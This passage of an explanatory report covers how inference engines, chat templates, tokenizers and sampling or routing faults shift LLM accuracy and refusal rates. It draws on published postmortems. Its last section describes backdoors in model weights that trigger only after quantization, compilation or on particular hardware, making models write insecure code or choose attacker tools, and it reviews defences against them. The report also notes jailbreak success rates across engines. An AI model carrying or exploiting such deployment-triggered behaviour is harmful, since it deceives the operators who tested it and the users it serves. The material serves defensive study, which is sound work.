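where θ is the strength of the penalty and 1 turns it off. Ollama's parameter reference gives a default of 1.1, applied over the last 64 tokens. Suppose a model is working through a sum and needs to copy a number from the line above. If the right token has a logit of 20 and a wrong one 19, the penalty lowers the right one to 18.2 and the wrong one wins. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because the code picks the top token after applying the penalty. The engine llama.cpp, on which Ollama builds, leaves the penalty off by default, according to the *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025).

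Pape and colleagues removed one cause at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K again:

| Engine and setting | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference library | 84.23% | 78.47% |
| Ollama, as installed | 74.30% | 61.87% |
| Ollama, extra start token removed | 82.64% | 69.22% |
| Ollama, repetition penalty off | 75.97% | 73.54% |
| LMDeploy, as installed | 84.53% | 73.54% |
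| LMDeploy, extra start token removed | – | 78.24% |

For Llama, the extra start token accounts for most of the loss in Ollama. For the DeepSeek model, which reasons at length and so repeats itself more, the penalty did more damage than the start token. The gains from fixing each problem separately add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so either fix alone was probably enough to correct some of the answers. Qwen3 4B has no start token in its template, and turning off the penalty left its average unchanged.

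Part of the start-token effect may come from the experiment's setup, because Pape and colleagues prepared their prompts outside the engine. Someone who lets Ollama apply its own template may get only one start token, since the engine and its template can be built to work together. The result still matters for evaluators, who often prepare prompts outside the engine for the same reason Pape and colleagues did.

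Defaults can also change between versions of an engine. According to a copy of vLLM's *generative models* documentation, vLLM applies the sampling settings recommended by the model's creator unless told otherwise. An earlier release, described in vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, ignored those settings unless the operator asked for them. An application that never sets a temperature can therefore start sampling differently after an upgrade. This can affect safety because, in the quantization tests by Chen and colleagues, sampling settings changed how often a model complied with harmful instructions.

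### Smaller causes and the jailbreak test

After correcting for these defaults, Pape and colleagues still found numerical differences, but their effects were smaller and less predictable. Prefix caching changes the order of additions, and turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches and replay it with one command, shifted GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points in either direction.

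A third cause was ties. When two tokens have the same 16-bit logit, PyTorch picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy's kernel runs parallel threads, and its pick depends on thread timing. Making it follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions, and changed other scores little or not at all. Pape and colleagues also compared the models' internal values layer by layer and found that small differences built up across the layers rather than coming from any single layer.

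Pape and colleagues then tested two models on JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine, while Llama 3.1 8B was robust on all of them. In vLLM, 51.8% of the attacks succeeded against the DeepSeek model and 2.0% against Llama. A model that complies with about half of the attacks is probably near the threshold between refusing and complying on many of them, so a small change can alter its response. The study traced causes only on the maths and science tests, so it isn't clear whether the 8.9-point variation came from the engines' defaults, which an operator could correct, or from rounding.

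The study doesn't cover production load or hosted services, where the provider can change the model, hardware or settings without notice. A small check with batches of four left out Ollama and llama.cpp, so it provides little evidence about the largest gaps. The results are limited to models of up to 30 billion parameters and to particular engine versions, such as vLLM 0.10.2 and Ollama 0.13.5. Because the researchers applied the chat templates themselves, the scores don't reflect template errors, which are common.

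### How a chat template builds a prompt

A chat template marks who wrote each message and usually ends the prompt with a generation prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and that this marker leads it to write a reply.

Here is how the question "What is the capital of France?" might come out with a correct template and with two common errors:

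| Part of the prompt | Correct | Start token doubled | Generation prompt missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | one start token | two start tokens | one start token |
| Before the question | marker for the user's turn | marker for the user's turn | marker for the user's turn |
| Question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
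| After the question | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker |
| End of the prompt | marker for the assistant's turn | marker for the assistant's turn | nothing |

Without the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A doubled start token typically appears when the template writes one and the tokenizer adds another. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* shows that the tokenizer adds such tokens in a separate stage after splitting the text, so it is easy to apply that stage to a finished prompt by mistake. llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos* fixed an error of this kind, where the engine and the template could conflict over which one should add the token.

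The markers differ between models, even between two chat models trained from the same base model. An engineer who switches models but keeps the old template sends markers that the new model has never learned.

### Errors in released models

Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a well-documented example. An engineer sent 4,000 test requests to it on vLLM 0.11.0 to see how often it produced valid tool calls, structured requests to run a program such as a web search. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 of them with no format errors. On vLLM there were only 218. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes three causes:

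- The generation prompt was missing. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function explicitly declares. Moonshot's function accepted the option for the generation prompt without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it with no error message.
- Empty messages turned into stray text. vLLM converted an empty message into a list with one empty item, and the template, which expected plain text, wrote out the list's programming code in the prompt.
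- The parser was too strict. Kimi sometimes gave a tool call an identifier such as "search:2" instead of the official form, which begins with "functions.", and vLLM then discarded a call that was otherwise valid. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the identifiers in earlier messages before the model sees them.

After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 others still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate. The weights were the same throughout, but someone testing the downloaded model would have missed two safeguards that exist only in Moonshot's software.

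Moonshot had changed the template before that. According to its changelog, which FriendliAI reproduces, it fixed a bug on 15 July 2025 that broke multi-turn tool calls. Three days later it changed the template again, along with the default system prompt. Anyone still using files downloaded before then was running the same model with the old default system prompt.

For Kimi K3, Moonshot replaced the text template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes. The tokenizer therefore no longer has to recognise markers in a finished text. But vLLM had to implement the program in both Python and Rust, and the two versions have to agree.

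Tokenizers have had errors too. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports that the Hugging Face version of Mistral Small 3.1 split some words wrongly. The correct tokenizer turns 'The', with its quotation marks, into three tokens. The faulty one treated the opening quotation mark and the T as the end of a contraction like "don't", so it split "The" into "T" and "he" and produced four tokens. Mistral found that fewer than 1% of tokens differed. Developers who fine-tuned the model with the faulty tokenizer trained it on the wrong tokens, though Mistral expects the effect to fade with more training.

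Hugging Face released a fix in November 2025, listed in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.2*, and added a warning for affected files. The warning then appeared for models that may not have the fault. A 2026 user report on Hugging Face describes one such model, Poolside's Laguna XS 2.1. Its tokenizer contains the flagged pattern, but users can't tell whether Poolside trained the model with it. Following the warning's advice overwrites a different part of the tokenizer and leaves the flagged pattern in place.

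Other errors came from the library itself. NewReleases' *Release v5.7.0*, a copy of Hugging Face's release notes from April 2026, mentions a bug that loaded the wrong type of tokenizer and made models such as DeepSeek R1 perform worse. When the library turned Llama 3's tokens back into text, an old default deleted the space before full stops and exclamation marks, until Transformers' *fix* switched it off in 2026. The deletion is harmless in ordinary prose but can change a computer command, because "ls ." and "ls." mean different things.

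### Templates and refusals

None of these bug reports measured refusals, but other research suggests that the markers affect whether a model refuses. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), most of the 7-billion-parameter models tested gave more harmful answers when prompted with another model's template. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that standard safety training still leaves models sensitive to changes in formatting.

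A wrong template could weaken refusals more than it weakens general knowledge, possibly because models learn to refuse partly in response to the chat markers themselves. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that when a model trained on another model's harmless answers, its safety fell faster and further if the training texts included the markers. The paper suggests that this training overwrites a learned link between the markers and refusing, but this is still a hypothesis.

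Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compared Ollama with vLLM and Hugging Face's TGI on three small models at temperature zero. Llama 3.2 1B refused 88% to 95% of harmful AdvBench requests in Ollama, depending on the precision, but only 54% in the other two engines. The model's score on knowledge tests varied by just four points. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the overall safety score differed by only three to seven points.

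Lower precision can't explain the loss, because Ollama ran 4-bit and 8-bit versions and the other engines ran 16-bit ones. Banterhearts suspects that the templates caused it, since Ollama's files carry their own. But Ollama's weights also came in a different format, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The refusal counts are also uncertain, because a program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, and an AI judge agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. Sending identical tokens to all the engines, as Pape and colleagues tried to do, would show whether the template is responsible.

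### Requests that never reach the model

An engine can also refuse a request before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same request, with a list of available tools, to four engines with default settings:

| Engine | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ollama | rejected the request for Phi-3 and Gemma 3; accepted it for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.2 |
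| llama.cpp | ran all the models tested, including the same Phi-3 and Gemma 3 files |
| vLLM | rejected the request for both models tested, until the operator turned on two options |
| SGLang | accepted the request but returned the tool call as ordinary text |

Ollama uses a setting in the model's template to decide whether to accept a request that includes tools, regardless of what the model can do. The test program saved each rejection as an ordinary assistant message, so a simple analysis scored Phi-3 and Gemma 3 at 0% although neither had run. When Tang and Zheng put the tool list into the prompt as text, Gemma 3 4B made valid calls in every turn it completed. The same change lowered Llama 3.2's rate of valid calls from 60% to 44%, because the prompt no longer used the model's built-in format. Each rate comes from only eight episodes, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the rejections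 are not in doubt.

The same mistake could make an unsafe agent look safe. If a test counts how often an agent uses a tool to cause harm and the engine rejects every request that includes tools, the agent gets a perfect score. Evaluators can avoid this by recording errors separately from the model's answers.

### What papers report about their software

A reader can allow for these effects only by knowing which software produced a result. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used a language model to find 9,018 that ran open models locally. They then checked what each one disclosed:

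| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a list of the software it needs | 3,860 | 42.8% |
| Code without such a list | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| A link outside GitHub, which the survey did not examine | 663 | 7.4% |
| A GitHub link to deleted, empty or documentation-only pages | 460 | 5.1% |
| No code, but the name of the engine | 820 | 9.1% |
| No code and no engine named | 1,437 | 15.9% |

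About 43% of the papers gave readers a realistic chance of rebuilding the stack. This is a generous estimate, because software lists often omit version numbers. The researchers checked 50 papers at each stage and agreed with the language model's classification 88% to 96% of the time.

What they recommend reporting depends on who controls the software:

| Where the model runs | What to report |
|---|---|
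| The evaluator's own machines | engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, template handling and optimisation settings |
| A hosted platform | provider, exact model name, date, all request settings and any version identifier that the service returns |
| A router that forwards requests | the router's version and rules, the provider and model behind each request, and any retries |

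For hosted models, they advise repeating important tests and treating each result as valid only for when the test was run. They also recommend publishing per-question results alongside the average. Leaderboards should name their engine and, where possible, run each model on both a reference library and a fast engine and publish the difference.

Pape and colleagues ask engine developers to offer a slower, deterministic mode for checking results. Hosted services should return a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the provider updates the software behind the service, because users can't tell from a fixed random seed that these updates have happened.

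## Sampling and routing faults in production services

Users of a hosted model can't inspect the software that serves it, so they mostly learn about its faults from the company that runs it. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One of them was in the code that finds the most likely tokens. OpenAI and Google later reported faults too, but no company has published measurements of how such a fault affected refusals.

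### Top-k and top-p

Nearly all of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary would be nonsense at any given point in a text. Each has a tiny probability, but there are so many that random sampling would occasionally pick one. Sampling code therefore often discards the unlikely tokens before it draws.

Top-*k* keeps the *k* likeliest tokens. Top-*p* sorts the tokens from likeliest to least likely and keeps the first *m*, where *m* is the smallest number for which

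$$p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}+\dots+p_{(m)}\ge P$$

Here *p*₍₁₎ is the highest probability, *p*₍₂₎ is the next highest, and *P* is the chosen threshold. Both methods then divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and considers four words:

| Next word | Model's probability | Top-*k*, *k* = 2 | Top-*p*, *P* = 0.9 | After a fault drops "Canberra" |
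|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 | – |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | – | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Perth | 0.04 | – | – | 0.11 |

Top-*p* keeps three words here because the probabilities of the first two add up to only 0.87. If the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, top-*p* would have kept only that word, while top-*k* would still have kept two.

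In the last column, a fault has removed the most likely word. The code rescales the remaining probabilities as usual, so they still add up to 1 (the column shows 1.01 because of rounding). The model now answers "Sydney" two-thirds of the time instead of a quarter. With greedy decoding, it would always answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra".

Losing the top token does the most damage when its probability, *p*₍₁₎, is high, because the remaining probabilities grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*₍₁₎). The factor is 2.6 in this example. If the right token had a probability of 0.98 and was dropped, the factor would be 50, and a token with a 1% chance would be sampled half the time.

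### Three faults in Claude's service

Anthropic offers Claude through its own service and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip: Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. The intention is that users get answers of the same quality from all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how this failed:

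| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | from 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| TPU servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | no figure |
| The same fault | Sonnet 4 | 25 August – 2 September | no figure |
| Approximate top-*k* returned wrong tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | from 25 or 26 August; rollbacks from 4 September | no figure |

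The first fault misrouted some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent more short requests to these servers. Two days later, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted reached 16% for an hour. The postmortem doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

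About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect many users because an agent sends so many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 45 requests would be enough for a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors were not independent, because routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so some users got many bad answers while others saw no problem. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

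The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code sometimes had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

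Anthropic had disclosed part of this before the postmortem. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic blamed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 on "a rollout of our inference stack". Willison adds that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic had promised not to change a released model's weights without changing its version number. Because that promise concerns only weights, it doesn't cover faults in the inference stack.

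### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault originated in the previous year. Claude models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more, which leaves the next-token probabilities on different chips. Top-*p* sampling requires sorting these probabilities, which is slow across chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-*k* operation, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least likely ones. Those mistakes should hardly matter, since the model would rarely sample such tokens.

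In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround for that case and postponed work on the underlying cause.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the part of a TPU that processes them works in FP32. XLA, the compiler for these chips, can save time by converting some operations to FP32, which the setting xla_allow_excess_precision allows by default. As a result, two operations that should have selected the same token as most likely used slightly different values.

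As a simplified example, suppose the first operation uses FP32 and computes a highest probability of 0.4512. The second keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the probabilities in BF16, which rounds 0.4512 down to 0.45117. The most likely token is now just below the threshold, so the code discards it.

By 11 August 2025, engineers had reproduced the problem in a small program and found that the compiler was behaving as designed. Two weeks later they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Because they believed they had eliminated the root cause, they also removed the December workaround.

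But the workaround had been hiding a second problem, a bug in the compiler itself. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate top-*k* operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Removing the workaround exposed users to these errors.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Because batch sizes vary with traffic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

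Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. User reports then suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, and Anthropic rolled back the change there on 12 September. The evidence that Sonnet 4 was affected is weaker. An entry from 9 September in Anthropic's status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it among the affected models. According to the later postmortem, engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there as a precaution.

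While investigating, the engineers found that exact top-*k* was no longer as slow as it had been. They switched to it, accepted a small loss of efficiency, and moved some more operations to FP32. Anthropic warned that the corrected code might include slightly different tokens near the top-*p* threshold, so a few users might need to adjust their settings.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try it out by hand and release it to a small group first. Anthropic gives several reasons why this wasn't enough:

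- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score.
- The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily.
- The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports seemed to describe random variation.
- Privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the faults.
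- Staff had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, they did not at first suspect that day's load-balancing change.

An average score can easily hide a rare routing fault. Suppose a test of 500 questions passes through the same router as users' requests, and the router sends four of the questions (0.8%) to the wrong servers. Even if the fault makes all four answers wrong, the score falls by less than a point, while the score of a model that gets 80% right varies by about 1.8 points by chance alone. A test that connects directly to a correctly configured server would not encounter the fault.

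Some outside engineers thought Anthropic should have tested the code more directly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticised "the apparent absence of unit tests" (small automatic tests of single functions). Hearn pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results, and that Anthropic's planned changes relied mainly on more evaluations.

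The criticism is reasonable because a test could compare the approximate operation with an exact one and fail whenever the most likely token is missing. That check needs no benchmark and is not affected by the model's ability to recover from errors. But it would have had to run on TPUs, with the right batch sizes and the same surrounding operations as the live service. A test of the function alone could easily have passed despite the fault.

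Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

### Later faults in serving software

Other companies have since published shorter accounts. They do so voluntarily and only about faults they have noticed, so the known cases don't show how common such faults are.

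OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than one large one, and that two of them were in the serving system. The clearest was a bug in constrained sampling, the code that enforces a required output format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and Codex sometimes switched language in the middle of an answer. In one example, an English explanation of code ends in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

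The other cause was hardware. The team ran evaluations on each type of machine in the service and found slightly worse results on some of the older ones. A statistical model of which users kept coming back gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo doesn't say how large the difference was or whether it came from rounding, faulty chips or different software.

The team also compared the exact tokens that versions of its software from several months had sent to the model. It found two extra line breaks around the tool description and concluded that they didn't affect performance. This kind of comparison would reveal many of the template errors in the previous section without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

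To reduce the number of possible causes, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off for some users, and was removing 80 more when it published the report. Each flag can double the number of possible configurations, so nobody could have tested them all. OpenAI also moved its own staff to the setup that customers use, and changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it.

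Constrained sampling has also caused problems elsewhere. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide describes a feature that makes Claude's answers follow a format chosen by the developer. For almost ten hours in April 2026, answers that used this feature with some kinds of grammar (the rules that define the format) were of lower quality, according to a copy of Anthropic's notice kept by the monitoring service Pingoru (2026). Requests without structured outputs were unaffected, so an ordinary benchmark run during those hours would not have detected the problem.

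An older fault of this type was easier to spot because it produced output in an invalid format, which a program can detect automatically. According to OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024), some customers received such output for almost 50 hours.

Google had a similar problem in June 2026, when a configuration error made two Gemini image models produce blurred pictures for more than 15 hours without returning errors. A developer describes Google's notice in a forum post, *Possible residual image quality degradation after June 18-19 incident*. According to a status message reproduced in APIYI's *Google’s official status page confirms the Nano Banana 2K/4K issue* (2026), the fault affected only the two higher resolutions, 2K and 4K, so tests at a lower resolution would have missed it.

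The developer suspected that some of the blur had remained after the fix. Among 579 images, most types of view showed no significant change, but median sharpness in one type fell by 19%. This is weak evidence of a lasting fault, because that type had only 23 images from before the incident and 63 from after it, and comparing several types makes it more likely that one would differ by chance.

Faults that stop requests are easier to notice than faults that return normal-looking answers, such as the 2025 routing fault, which lasted about a month before the first fix. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) explains that in January 2026 a configuration mismatch between the company's inference servers overloaded some of them. Users saw more errors for about two hours in total, and Anthropic published the cause the same day it fixed the problem.

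### Changes to prompts and product settings

An application can also give worse answers when the inference engine is working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced a new wave of complaints to three product changes and found that the inference layer was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it respond faster. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, scores on one of them fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

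The remaining change was a software bug outside the engine. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. From 26 March it deleted that reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version, much as the December workaround had hidden a different fault.

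Whether a fault lies in the inference software or in the product built on it affects which tests can detect it. An evaluator who sends prompts directly to the model's API can detect a fault in the sampling code but not a new system prompt in Claude Code. Testing the finished product covers both, but the result alone doesn't show which layer is responsible. OpenAI's investigation of Codex found causes of both kinds. Besides the sampling bug and the old hardware, it identified a product feature that summarises long conversations to make room for more text. Accuracy fell when Codex used this feature repeatedly in one conversation.

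Some cases can't be classified. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) preserves a May 2026 status log showing that OpenAI investigated reports of GPT-5.5 performing worse for some users. The head of the Codex team then said engineers had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of degraded performance in Codex. OpenAI didn't say what the issues were, as Editor J notes in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

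### What is known about refusals

None of these reports measured an effect on safety behaviour. They describe wrong characters, broken code, forgetfulness, lower benchmark scores and blurred images. Anthropic lists safety evaluations among its usual checks but gives no safety results for any of the three faults of 2025, so it is unknown whether Claude refused more or fewer harmful requests during those faults.

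The top-*k* fault, at least, could plausibly affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. If a model gives a 98% probability to a first word that leads to a refusal, losing that word forces the reply to begin differently. The next most likely word might start another refusal, such as "Sorry" in place of "I", or it might start a helpful answer, though the model could still refuse a sentence later. The fault could also turn a helpful reply into a refusal. Engineers could test for these effects by running the same harmful prompts through the faulty and the corrected sampling code, on the hardware and batch sizes that trigger the bug.

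For a routing fault, the share of affected requests limits the possible change in the overall refusal rate. If a fraction *f* of harmful requests reaches faulty servers, the rate is

$$R=(1-f)\,R_{\text{normal}}+f\,R_{\text{faulty}}$$

and it can differ from the normal rate by at most *f*. If harmful requests were misrouted as often as others, the fault of August 2025 could have changed the refusal rate by at most 0.8 percentage points at first and 16 points in its worst hour. The limit applies only to the average across all users. With sticky routing, a person whose conversation had reached a faulty server would usually have stayed there, and for that person the relevant figure is the refusal rate on that server alone.

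## Model weights built to misbehave only in some deployments

The faults in the previous section were accidental, but someone who publishes a model can also exploit differences between stacks deliberately, by building weights that behave well on the stack used for testing and badly on the one that serves users. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. Most known backdoors respond to a secret phrase in the prompt, so a tester could in principle find them on any stack. The backdoors in this section also depend on the number format, compiler or chip used in deployment.

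In computer security, this weakness is called a gap between time of check and time of use. In the classic case, an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Here the operator makes the change by quantizing the weights, compiling the model or moving it to another chip, so the attacker doesn't need to swap anything.

The attacker controls the weights, which they might publish on a site such as Hugging Face, but not the victim's prompts, software or hardware. The attack works if the victim tests the model on one stack, serves it on another without repeating the tests, and uses the kind of stack the attacker expected.

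Quantization rounds a model's weights, so many different models can produce the same quantized file. With a scale of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.08 and 0.12 both become 0.1. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models can behave differently at full precision and still become identical after quantization. Testing the original model therefore can't establish how the quantized version behaves.

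### From quantization to hardware

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) first demonstrated the attack on language models. Its malicious version of StarCoder 3B, a coding model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision but only 2.8% in an 8-bit format. The unmodified model scored 70.5%, so a tester comparing the two at full precision would have preferred the malicious one. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) extended the attack to nine GGUF formats. Volunteers often convert models to GGUF and upload the results, so they could spread a malicious model without knowing it.

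Other researchers found that smaller numerical differences are enough:

- **Compilation:** a 2025 paper by Chen, Peng and colleagues, which Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) cite in *FLOATDOOR*, describes models that behave normally until a compiler optimises them.
- **Hardware:** Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, built image classifiers that mislabel a chosen picture on one type of Nvidia GPU but not on another. This worked in over 90% of attempts for almost every pair of GPUs.
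- **Optimised execution:** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, built language models that give the attacker's answer only if the prompt contains a secret token and the operator has turned on an optimisation. With PyTorch's compiler, the average success rate was 85.1%.
- **Serving platform:** Loose and colleagues made Qwen3-8B write vulnerable code in 49.0% of tests on one type of GPU and 15.7% on another. The rate for a baseline version was 11.8%.

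An attacker can target a base model that someone else supplied. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack through an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a model to specialise it. The attacker leaves the base model unmodified and doesn't know which quantization settings the victim will use.

### Comparing the tested and the deployed version

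The most direct defence is to run the same tests on the original and quantized versions of a model and look for differences. Dardini and colleagues modified two translation models to swap the terms for friend and foe in military messages. At 16 bits, neither model swapped any of these terms, but in 4-bit NF4 they swapped 82% and 85% of them. Testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the harmful behaviour in all their experiments.

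Even a much rarer behaviour is easy to find if it appears on ordinary prompts. In one test in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), quantization made a model insert the word "McDonald's" into 22% of its answers. A tester who tried twenty independent prompts would have only a 0.7% chance of never seeing it.

Comparing a model's behavior before and after quantization is much less effective against a backdoor that also needs a secret token. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that depend on both quantization and a trigger in the text. Without the trigger, none of the six models chose the tool the attacker wanted. The paper recommends comparing the same weights at full precision and in every quantized format, ideally while also searching for possible triggers. It also reports that forcing tool calls into a fixed format stopped models from choosing the wrong tool but not from passing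 harmful arguments to the right one.

A difference between versions doesn't prove an attack, since quantization can also weaken refusals by accident, but an operator can reject the quantized version without knowing the cause. Checking where the file came from doesn't rule out an attack either. Liu and Tsai point out that rebuilding a quantized file from its source shows only that the conversion was faithful, and the source weights may themselves be malicious.

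### Repairing quantized models

Defenders can use several methods to try to remove a quantization backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. The simplest is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them, but it is hard to choose the right amount. In Seo and colleagues' tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 removed most of the harmful behaviour. Reducing it to 0.0001 left attack success rates of up to 47.6%, and raising it to 0.01 severely damaged the model. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure how much noise is enough.

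QVec, which Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) present in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its rounding error and then quantizes again:

$$W'=W-\alpha\,\big(Q(W)-W\big)$$

Here *Q*(*W*) is the quantized model and α sets the size of the correction. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.1. The rounding error is −0.04, so with α = 0.3 the corrected weight is 0.152, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.126 and still rounds to 0.1. The method changes the rounded value mainly for weights near the midpoint between two levels. It assumes that the quantization tool is trustworthy and always rounds the same way.

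Two other methods from 2026 also change the weights or their rounding. QuantGuard uses 1,000 harmless examples to decide how to round each weight, and FlipGuard modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors.

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction to each layer's output. The defender runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model. At each layer, the method feeds the same input *z* to the original and the quantized weights and records how their outputs differ. It then finds the directions in which these differences are largest and restores the original output along them:

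$$f_{\text{repaired}}(z)=f_Q(z)+\big(f_F(z)-f_Q(z)\big)P$$

*f*_F is the layer at full precision, *f*_Q is the layer after quantization, and *P* keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the chosen directions. The operator can store the correction as two small matrices, so they don't need the full-precision model while serving users.

Seo and colleagues compared these methods on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using three older attacks and three harmful behaviours: inserting a phrase, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. They also tried most of the methods on a newer attack that works differently:

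| Defence | Highest attack success left, older attacks | Average attack success left, newer attack | Change in knowledge score, older attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.2% | – |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9% | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | not reported | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QVec | 6.2% | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 69.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |
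| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 |

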